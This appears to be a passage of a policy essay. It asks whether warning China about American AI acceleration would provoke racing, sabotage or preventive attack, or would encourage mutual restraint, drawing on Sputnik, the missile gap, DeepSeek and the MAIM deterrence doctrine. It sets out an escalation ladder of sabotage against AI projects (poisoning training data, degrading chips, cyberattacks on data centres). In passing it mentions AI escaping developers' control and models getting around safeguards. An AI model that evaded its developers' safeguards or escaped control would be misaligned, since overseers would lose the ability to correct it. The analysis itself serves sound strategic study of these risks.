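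The Soviet leaders had not expected the uproar either. Nikita Khrushchev congratulated the engineers by telephone and went to bed, and *Pravda* gave the launch a few paragraphs. A day later it filled most of its front page with the news and led with congratulations from an American scientist. Harford, in *Korolev's Triple Play*, describes this as the moment when the Kremlin realised how important the launch was. The American alarm had shown Khrushchev how valuable such launches were, and at his urging Korolev's team hurriedly prepared a second satellite, which carried a dog into orbit on 3 November.

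### What the alarm paid for

The US government created two agencies within a year. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to run ambitious military research, including space research. Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, the civilian space agency, on 29 July, and it opened on 1 October.

Congress also spent heavily on science and education. It more than doubled the National Science Foundation's (NSF) appropriation to $134 million for the year beginning July 1958, according to NSF's history. The National Defense Education Act, which Congress passed that summer, provided more than a billion dollars, according to WVIA (2007). In its first year the act provided $30.5 million for student loans at 1,201 institutions and fellowships for 1,000 graduate students.

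Some of this was under way before Sputnik. The NSF's budget had already more than doubled, from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $39 million in fiscal 1957. Before the education act, the Senate had passed bills for federal education funding in each of the three previous Congresses, but all of them had died in the House, according to a Senate account reproduced by STS Infrastructures.

On the day Sputnik went up, Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, reminded his chairman of those failures. He suggested promoting the next bill as a defence measure, and its sponsors put "defense" in the title. In the House, the bill's coauthor, Carl Elliott, cut short a trip to South Dakota. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, an aide recalls him telling his staff, "This is our chance to do something."

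McClure used Sputnik much as Korolev had used his folder of American newspaper articles. Both had a proposal ready before the news came, and the rival's achievement gave them an argument their opponents found hard to resist. The size of a reaction is therefore a poor guide to how frightened the leaders are, because it also depends on who already has a plan.

### The missile gap

School physics lessons threatened nobody in Moscow. Missiles did, and here the Americans were racing against a Soviet force that hardly existed.

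The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States and might soon be able to destroy most American nuclear forces in a surprise attack. It followed an earlier scare about bombers. At a 1955 air show, the Soviets flew the same planes past foreign military observers several times, so the observers counted them more than once. American analysts forecast 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts that when CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be building that many, other analysts kept the figure of 500 but decided that the Soviets must have switched to missiles.

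In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel appointed by Eisenhower, warned that the danger could be greatest within a few years. Its secret report soon reached the press. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the forecasts behind the alarm mostly projected how many missiles the Soviets *could* deploy, but politicians compared those figures with what the United States actually planned to deploy. The Defense Department did not begin to present estimates of what the Soviets probably would do until January 1960.

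The agencies still disagreed widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, lists each agency's 1960 forecasts for mid-1961. The later figures come from the American intelligence agencies' joint estimates, including the one in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
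|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Later count by historians | 4 |

The high forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were useful to the people who promoted them. They justified more American missiles, which the Air Force would buy and operate, and they helped Democrats attack a Republican administration. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common excuse that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he was president. Kennedy had heard lower figures from the Eisenhower administration but preferred the Air Force's.

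Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether the Americans believed in Soviet power. The historian Timothy Naftali told the JFK Library forum that the Soviet leaders knew they were behind and feared that the United States would take advantage. They also had a spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs with access to the intelligence estimates, so Khrushchev could fit his bluff to what the Americans believed.

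The Americans had no spies in Moscow who could count Soviet missiles. In April 1960 a working group from several agencies could find only one operational ICBM site, at the Soviet test range. This contradicted the official estimate, but nobody could rule out that the group had missed other sites. Photographs from the first spy satellites largely settled the question in 1961.

The United States had begun planning its forces without that evidence. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, wanted to match the new Minuteman missile force to the Soviet one but did not know how large the Soviet force was. Gresham writes that the head of Strategic Air Command was pressing for 10,000 Minutemen, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built.

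The Soviet response came later and was much larger than the Americans expected. By October 1972, the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to an American estimate published by The Black Vault. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* faults the estimates of the 1960s for not accounting for how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American build-up. The Americans' mistaken belief in a missile gap thus helped cause the Soviet build-up, though the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also gave Moscow reasons to build more missiles.

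### Would the truth have calmed the race?

The missile gap is a strong argument for accurate information. If Americans had known in 1958 that the Soviets would have only four ICBMs in 1961, the Air Force would have struggled to justify a huge force, and Kennedy would have needed another campaign issue. McNamara later told Kennedy that the myth of the gap had done the nation great harm.

But the truth did less to slow the race once it came out. The United States kept building missiles after September 1961, even though its leaders knew they were ahead. By then the programmes had budgets, contractors and supporters in Congress. Analysts had also been slow to accept the low counts of Soviet missiles. Kaplan says nearly everyone in American intelligence assumed the Soviets wanted to be able to strike first. A handful of missiles was too few for a first strike, so accepting the count meant giving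 up that assumption.

Accurate news can also alarm the side that really is behind. The September estimate reassured Washington, but the Kennedy administration then had to decide whether to tell Khrushchev it knew his boasts were false. In October 1961 the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, did so in a public speech about American nuclear superiority. The following year Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he wanted them partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

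Sputnik and the missile gap therefore support conflicting conclusions about disclosure. The missile gap suggests that a state should give its rival true and detailed numbers, so that the rival does not imagine something worse. But a disclosure credible enough to correct exaggerated fears can also alarm a rival that had not been worried. The Soviets' written statements before Sputnik provoked nobody, largely because hardly any Americans believed or noticed them, and the launch in 1957 then caused panic. That episode is therefore weak evidence that telling a rival quietly is safer than letting it find out from a demonstration.

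A rival's reaction to news of AI acceleration depends partly on how much acceleration it already fears. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup would reassure Chinese planners if they assumed American progress had become five times as fast, but would give them a reason to race if they assumed nothing had changed.

### The American reaction to DeepSeek

The United States had a milder Sputnik experience in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well on many tests as OpenAI's best released reasoning model, apparently at a much lower cost. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

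As in 1957, officials had received an estimate of the gap beforehand. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead. Judged by release dates, this was about right, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only four months before R1. The newspaper nevertheless presents R1 as a challenge to the estimate. R1 still came as a shock, because a four-month lead is less reassuring when the competitor's model is free to download.

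The political response also followed plans that people had made in advance. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model can't have been the reason. But it was useful afterwards as a justification. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, saying R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, published a full-page advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

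Companies had been making that case for years. Transformer recounts that Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restrictions on American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article is openly critical of the race narrative, but some of the people it describes surely believed what they said. The missile gap also had sincere believers and people who profited from it, and McNamara thought the officials who created it were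 patriotic.

The US government did not respond to R1 by creating an agency on the scale of NASA or passing an equivalent of the education act. It mostly reduced regulation and encouraged private companies to build data centres, which they were already doing. In 2024, before R1, a commission that advises Congress on China had made a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme its first recommendation. R1 probably strengthened arguments for racing more than it changed anyone's plans.

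There is some evidence that one state's decision to race affects debate inside its rival. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with the statement that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it shows how American racing could weaken the position of the people in China most likely to support restraint.

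Transformer also argues that Washington misreads Chinese aims. It notes that China's main AI plan aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence. American planners who prepare for the most ambitious programme China could run, instead of the one it is running, would repeat the error of the missile forecasts.

### How closely a private warning resembles Sputnik

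Sputnik was a rival's public triumph, whereas an American warning to China might be a private message about danger. A secret briefing would not make headlines or give a senator the opening that Sputnik gave Johnson, but domestic politics would still matter. Korolev used newspaper articles to persuade a closed government in ten days, and Chinese ministries and AI companies that want bigger budgets could use an American briefing the same way. The briefing could also leak, and the Chinese government would then have to explain the American lead and why it had kept the warning secret.

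The reaction also depends on who was expected to be ahead. Sputnik and R1 shocked Americans because they had assumed they were leading. The Space Review observes that an American satellite would have surprised nobody, not even the Soviets, because people expected such feats from the United States. Beijing likewise expects American companies to lead in AI, so a warning would be less humiliating than Sputnik was. The Chinese shock that people usually compare to Sputnik came from a demonstration, the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program over a human Go champion.

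The American announcement of July 1955 is in some ways a closer parallel to an AI warning than Sputnik is. The country that most people expected to lead told the world that it planned to launch a satellite, and gave few technical details. The United States did not intend this as a challenge, but it started a race. Korolev could argue for racing because his missile was well advanced and he had a good chance of winning. A Chinese laboratory director could make the same case for AI if the gap looked small enough to close, but would find it harder if the laboratory lacked the computing power.

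News of danger could affect a rival differently from news of success. Russell treated Sputnik as a danger too, but the danger was Soviet strength, and the obvious remedy was more American strength. If a government warns that AI developers may lose control of their own systems, building similar systems faster is a much less obvious remedy. But a government cannot warn that its AI research is speeding up dangerously without also revealing that it is speeding up, and a suspicious rival may take in only the news of the speed-up.

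An offer to cooperate may not change that reading. After Sputnik, the Soviets offered to carry American instruments on one of their satellites. Quarles told the National Security Council that the government was inclined to find a good reason to refuse. He thought the American instruments were better, so the United States stood to lose more than it gained. Chinese officials would probably judge an American proposal to slow down the same way, asking first what they would lose and whether it would preserve the American lead.

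## Whether a warning invites sabotage or preventive attack

A rival that cannot keep up with the leader, and cannot steal enough to close the gap, may try to stop the leader instead. It could corrupt a training run, cut the power to a data centre or, at the extreme, fire missiles at it. A warning might provoke this by persuading the rival that it is running out of time.

### Why a state that is falling behind might strike first

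The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would usually leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot credibly promise to leave its rival alone, because once it is much stronger it will have little reason to keep the promise and no court can enforce it. The declining state can foresee this, so it may fight while it still has a chance.

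Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that whether a rising state can buy off its rival depends on how much and how fast its power grows. If the growth is slow, the state can make concessions along the way, but if its power jumps, nothing it can concede now makes up for what the rival stands to lose later. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that in Powell's account, bargaining can collapse even when both states have complete information. So a rival could still attack after an honest warning that it fully believes.

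A worked example shows when a preventive attack would make sense for China. Suppose China keeps 40 units of whatever it values if no overwhelming American lead in AI emerges, and 5 if one does. Attacking now would leave it with 15 after the losses from fighting. If China thinks the probability of an overwhelming lead is p, waiting is worth 40 − 35p on average. Attacking is better only if p is above (40 − 15)/(40 − 5), or about 0.71.

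Suppose that Washington is three times as likely to send a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. The warning then triples the odds China assigns to the danger being real. If China started with a probability of 0.6, it moves to 0.82 and attacks. If it started at 0.3, it moves only to 0.56 and waits. The warning causes an attack only if China's initial probability was between about 0.45 and 0.71. Below that range China still waits, and above it China would have attacked anyway.

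News can also make a rival less likely to attack. If China put the chance of an overwhelming lead at 0.8, evidence three times likelier in a world without such a lead would lower that chance to 0.57. METR's estimate of a doubled pace could have that effect on officials who had expected a much faster one.

Patell and Guest list several things a rival may doubt: whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy its adversaries. A warning about AI acceleration mostly bears on whether the United States is on track. If Chinese leaders think there is only a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, then even complete certainty that the Americans are on track leaves p at 0.7, just under the threshold for attacking. They would attack only if the warning also changed their minds about what AI can do. Doubts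 about American intentions affect the 5 units instead. If that figure were 15, attacking would never beat waiting, which is why ways of reassuring a rival matter so much.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known application of this logic to AI treats the threat of attack as a way to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first because the other could still destroy it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Their co-author is the Wang whose advertisement had urged Trump to win the "AI War".

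"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Chinese leaders would have reason to act against an American project because the United States could use a superintelligence it controlled to dictate terms to China, and one it lost control of would endanger everyone, including China. An American promise to behave well would address only the first danger.

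The threats escalate in steps, beginning with spying on the developers' messages and devices. Saboteurs then tamper with training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody can be sure why. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

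Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people, and METR found that people were still doing the central work at Anthropic. If the United States gave Beijing an accurate warning in late 2026, it would therefore say that the companies are getting closer to an intelligence recursion but haven't reached it.

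MAIM works only if rivals can see each other's projects. A government that sees too little may sabotage a data centre that only runs chatbots, or miss a dangerous project until it is too late to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They hope that AI systems could eventually inspect a data centre's code and report only whether it is building a forbidden model. They also want states to agree not to bury or fortify data centres, because "rumors alone can spark fears" of a secret bid for dominance. On this view, some disclosure makes everyone safer, as long as the disclosed project remains easy to sabotage.

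Suppose the worked example also lets China sabotage the project covertly, which lowers China's payoff by 3 units, cuts the chance of an overwhelming lead by a quarter, and draws no retaliation from the United States. Sabotage is then China's best option when p is between about 0.34 and 0.84. Below that range China does better to wait, and above it to attack openly. Adding this option makes war less likely but some hostile act more likely. If a warning raises p from 0.6 to 0.82, China sabotages the project instead of attacking it. If a warning raises p from 0.3 to 0.56, China also sabotages the project, whereas without that option it would have done nothing.

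### Could the threat of sabotage work?

Critics doubt that either country could monitor the other's AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are visible but are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm can matter just as much and can't be photographed. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials for this reason. He also warns that if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American analysts might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, prompting sabotage and Chinese retaliation. Spying adds to the confusion, because an intelligence service that breaks into a laboratory to check its progress looks just like one that is there to steal.

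An official warning could reveal some things that satellites miss, such as whether algorithms are improving faster. But a government that fears sabotage has reason to understate its progress, so a rival would wonder what the warning left out.

A rival with a clear view of another state's AI progress may still be unable to do much to stop it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other and both continue more slowly. The prospect of delay may not deter a government that believes it is competing for permanent dominance.

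The threat may not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Mazarr works at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He fears that each would watch the other with near paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

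It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI takes over research gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because no single step seems worth a war. MIRI adds that full automation of research is a very late place to draw the line. The plan for inspections is also circular, because a state needs them to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to obtain them by making that threat.

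Hendrycks replied to his critics in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). He and Khoja say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. Sabotage, they say, need not stop a determined rival for good, because even the threat of it forces the rival to spend money on protection. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the power grid could bring a nuclear response, and no state has tested how devastating it would have to be.

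The reply is persuasive about red lines but much less so about visibility. States would have poor visibility without MAIM too, but a doctrine that encourages them to attack despite it makes their mistakes more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on inspections to improve visibility in time, and neither government has agreed to any.

Delaney has since tried to quantify the dispute in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as its proponents describe. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a warning could increase the risk of attack.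 The first two imply a 42% chance of serious attacks, which would rise to 54% if a warning raised the 70% to 90% and changed nothing else.

Supporters of MAIM partly want that increase. Delaney lists making China more aware of the dangers of racing among the policies they should favour, since a rival that doesn't know about those dangers won't deter anyone. Someone who wants the United States to win the race would conclude from the same numbers that China should not be made more aware.

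### Why RAND's researchers think war unlikely

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees the same difficulty in how governments inform their own leaders. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) describes a choice between explaining to policymakers how powerful AI could become and saying little in the hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. He took the problem from RAND researchers, who found that preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

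Burdette and Demelash (2025) nevertheless judged the probability of war low in absolute terms after working through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. For war to occur, leaders must both expect a large shift in power that leaves them at a hostile rival's mercy and believe that force would prevent it without unbearable losses. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders will probably think they have time to catch up. If they expect a sudden shift, they still have to find an attack that would work without starting a general war that could ruin them anyway.

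Fearon, whose theory explains why a declining state might attack, doubts that AI would give it enough reason to. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-run nuclear force in a first strike, or defend perfectly against such a force. A country with one would therefore remain very hard to conquer or coerce. In the worked example, China would then keep far more than 5 units after losing the race. If it kept 20, an attack worth 15 would make no sense, however certain the American lead became.

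China may also have better options than attacking. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the same volume that it could let the Americans develop the technology first, spy on the results and try to use them better than the Americans do. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy what China hoped to copy. A warning meant for China could also reach Russia, which cannot count on catching up in this way. Delaney thinks Russia might have stronger reasons to attack than China does, as do Hendrycks and Khoja.

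Some of this reassurance depends on a slow transition. Mueller did not expect artificial general intelligence before the 2030s and assumed that governments would need several more years to use it widely. Mazarr expects a gradual and uneven transition with no single moment of defeat. The acceleration METR measured in November 2026 makes a slow approach to artificial general intelligence less likely, though armies and factories could still take years to adopt better models. Mueller also stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than its actual pace, and Mazarr considers perceptions at least as important as reality. Chinese leaders who wrongly thought their nuclear deterrent was about to become useless could still attack.

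*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leads them to underestimate the danger of AI escaping control. It also argues that states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were evidently in an intelligence explosion. A strong enough official warning could make that evident.

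Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. The sender of a warning may therefore be more dangerous than its recipient. If the United States warned China, and China responded by catching up quickly, American leaders who believed that advanced AI could give them a decisive strategic advantage might be tempted to stop China while they still could.

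### China's bomb, 1963–64

The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be a grave threat. In July 1963, Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

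American officials studied air strikes, sabotage and other ways to stop China from getting a nuclear bomb. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of a strike, and that a strike would only delay the bomb. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. They left open the possibility of striking if war broke out for some other reason, or of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

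The restraint fits the theory well. China's first few bombs would still leave the United States with an enormous nuclear advantage, so Washington risked little by waiting and a good deal by attacking. The United States did not attack, even though it had photographed the test site and knew its purpose in advance.

American analysts understood China's nuclear programme less well than they thought. They expected a plutonium bomb and predicted in August that the test would probably come after the end of the year. China used uranium-235 instead, from a plant that the analysts did not think was producing any yet. If American aircraft had bombed only the plutonium works, the test would still have gone ahead. A foreign service trying to disable an AI project would face the same problem if it did not know which models and computers the research depended on.

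### Osirak, 1981

Israel made the opposite decision about Iraq. In the 1970s Iraq bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France, and Israeli leaders feared that it would produce plutonium for weapons. In April 1979 saboteurs, whom most accounts link to Israel, blew up reactor parts stored in a French warehouse. France repaired the damage and the project continued. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor outside Baghdad.

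The balance of risks was different for Israel. Its leaders thought a single nuclear bomb could threaten the country's survival, and Iraq, at war with Iran, could do little to retaliate. The Israeli government also said it had to strike before Iraq's reactor started up, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

Iraq's response to the Osirak raid is the main argument against such attacks. Drawing on Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. After the raid, Saddam Hussein secretly started one that enriched uranium instead of making plutonium and employed far more people. French technicians and international inspectors had been able to visit Osirak, but inspectors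 discovered the scale of the new programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Defenders of the raid answer that it closed off the plutonium route and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. They may be right about the delay, but the raid also caused Israel to lose track of the programme.

An American AI project that survived an attack would probably change in the same way. Companies would move their work to guarded or scattered sites, publish less, and accept more government control. China would then know less about the project, and the project's managers would have strong reasons to hurry.

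Neither case involved a weaker state attacking a stronger one to stop it from getting ahead, as China would be doing if it attacked after an American warning. Israel is widely thought to have been the only nuclear power in its region, and Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greater when a state is protecting a monopoly. The United States in 1964 was far stronger than China. The Soviet Union was in roughly the weaker state's position after Hiroshima, and it chose to race.

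### Telling a rival or letting it find out

A state that mainly fears preventive attack has a reason to keep its AI project secret. A rival cannot attack a project it doesn't know about, and attacking may no longer be worthwhile if the rival learns of the project only after the lead has become overwhelming. But secrecy fails if the rival finds out while it can still act, and the concealment is then evidence of hostile plans.

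In the worked example, suppose that a secret project is ten times as likely when the United States is close to an overwhelming lead as when it isn't. If China initially thought there was a 0.3 probability that the United States was that close, discovering the project would raise its estimate to 0.81, above the 0.71 at which it attacks. A frank warning would raise the estimate only to 0.56. If China started at 0.6, the warning alone would set off an attack, while secrecy would leave some chance of avoiding one. That chance is probably small, because a government that already thinks an overwhelming lead is likelier than not will search very hard for the project.

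The Cuban missile crisis is the best historical illustration of how secrecy can raise the risk of attack. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba while assuring the Americans that it was sending no offensive weapons. Kennedy learned the truth from aerial photographs in October, when some of the missiles were nearly ready, and risked nuclear war to get them removed. The United States had openly put similar missiles in Turkey, which Khrushchev resented but did not threaten war to stop. Kennedy had other reasons to react strongly, since he had publicly warned against such missiles in Cuba and faced midterm elections in November. But the deception made it harder for him to believe anything the Soviets said about the missiles' purpose, and left him days to respond instead of months.

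Hiding AI acceleration would be harder than hiding missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily spot a giant data centre in the American desert, and that foreign services could get into most AI companies through a flaw in ordinary office software. METR and Anthropic have already published the main finding. Washington could still conceal a later and more dangerous stage, such as the moment when AI takes over the research completely.

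Sarah Kreps, in the volume that includes Mueller's and Fearon's chapters, argues that a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do is more dangerous than the technology's arrival. If she is right, a government should start telling its rival early, while the rival still has choices other than force, and update it often enough that no single briefing is a shock. It should be wary of giving a date. Israel knew from Osirak's planned start-up when its chance to attack would end, and China could draw a similar deadline from an American forecast that AI would take over the research by a particular month.

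## Why a warning could produce mutual restraint

A rival might respond to a warning with restraint because it concludes that the technology endangers both countries, for example because developers could lose control of it. It might also hold back because it sees the warning as a sign that the sender doesn't want to dominate it. These judgements are separate, since Chinese leaders could come to believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still think that Washington means to win the race.

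### A danger that both sides share

People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the version that supporters of racing assume. With China and the United States as the players, and China's payoff first, it looks like this:

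| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **China races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the United States holds back, China gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the United States races, China gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true of the United States. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each side would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

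A trust dilemma differs in one respect, which is that the best response to restraint is restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind. Their example uses these payoffs:

| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **China races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

China now has a reason to race only if it expects the United States to race, and it doesn't need to be very sure that the United States will hold back. If q is the probability that the United States holds back, restraint is worth 10q to China and racing is worth 1 + q, so restraint is better whenever q is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above one half. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far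 from perfect, as long as both sides see a race as bad enough.

Their case for these payoffs accepts the premises of people who want to race. If superintelligence is to give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, it must improve very fast, perhaps because AI is automating AI research. Otherwise, other countries would keep up or intervene. But the faster it improved, the less time there would be to learn how to control it, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would endanger the country that built it. A race could also start a war. Even a country that won and avoided both dangers would have given a few people the means to overthrow its government. Katzke and Futerman make this last point about American democracy, but the Chinese Communist Party would also have reason to fear a laboratory stronger than its army.

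Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly reach the same result by adjusting the first table. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because of the added risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain dominance. They conclude that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in a narrow sense, because on those numbers a state still does better by racing if the other side races, and equally well either way if the other side holds back. A state has a positive reason to hold back only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint.

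### What the rival has to believe

The first table can also show how dangerous a rival must think AI is. If China considers losing control exactly as bad as American domination, which is worth 0, it must see more than a 25% chance of losing control for racing alone to be worth less than 3. If Chinese leaders considered losing control much worse, at −20, a risk of just over 4% would be enough.

The argument depends on the risk that China thinks it would run itself. A Chinese official could believe that reckless American companies have a 30% chance of losing control, but that a disciplined Chinese project would have only a 10% chance. Racing alone would then be worth 3.6 to China, more than restraint, even though the official thinks the danger is real. The argument also fails if the official thinks the Americans are exaggerating the danger.

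Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of AI does not prevent a race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as disastrous as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead unless an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

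News of AI acceleration would not be enough to persuade a rival state that the danger is shared. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which does not show whether anyone will lose control of them. The American government would have to add evidence about control, such as cases in which models had got around their developers' safeguards, and explain why American companies were still building such models if the danger was so great.

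Both governments have to believe in the danger, and each has to know that the other does. If Washington sees a trust dilemma and Beijing sees a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing will race, and Washington will expect this and race too. A one-way briefing isn't enough to solve this, because the sender needs to learn how the other side interpreted it. A shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), calls for talks between officials and technical experts to reach a shared understanding of the dangers. It also calls for President Trump to oppose any attempt to develop superintelligence, including an American one. China would find a warning much easier to believe from a government that was already restraining its own companies.

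### Showing that the sender does not want to dominate

An aggressive government can promise to respect its neighbours just as easily as a peaceful one can. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is more informative because an aggressive state would have to give up more than it was willing to in order to send it. Patell and Guest ask whether any such signal could convince China that the United States would not use a decisive strategic advantage to crush it.

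The United States cannot show China that it is peaceful by accepting a loss that it would bear whatever it did later. An aggressive United States would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it could go on to dominate its rivals. It would therefore accept any loss that a peaceful United States would accept, and China would learn nothing from the sacrifice. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word is more promising. A public pledge carries such a penalty, because breaking it damages the state's reputation. In Patell and Guest's model, though, a pledge restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as the state's gain from domination.

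They call one obstacle the power-shift problem. A penalty that seems enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, and other countries might no longer be able to impose it. Their proposed escrow could face this problem. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the Americans broke their commitment. But an American government with overwhelming power might be able to take the chips back by force, or might not miss them.

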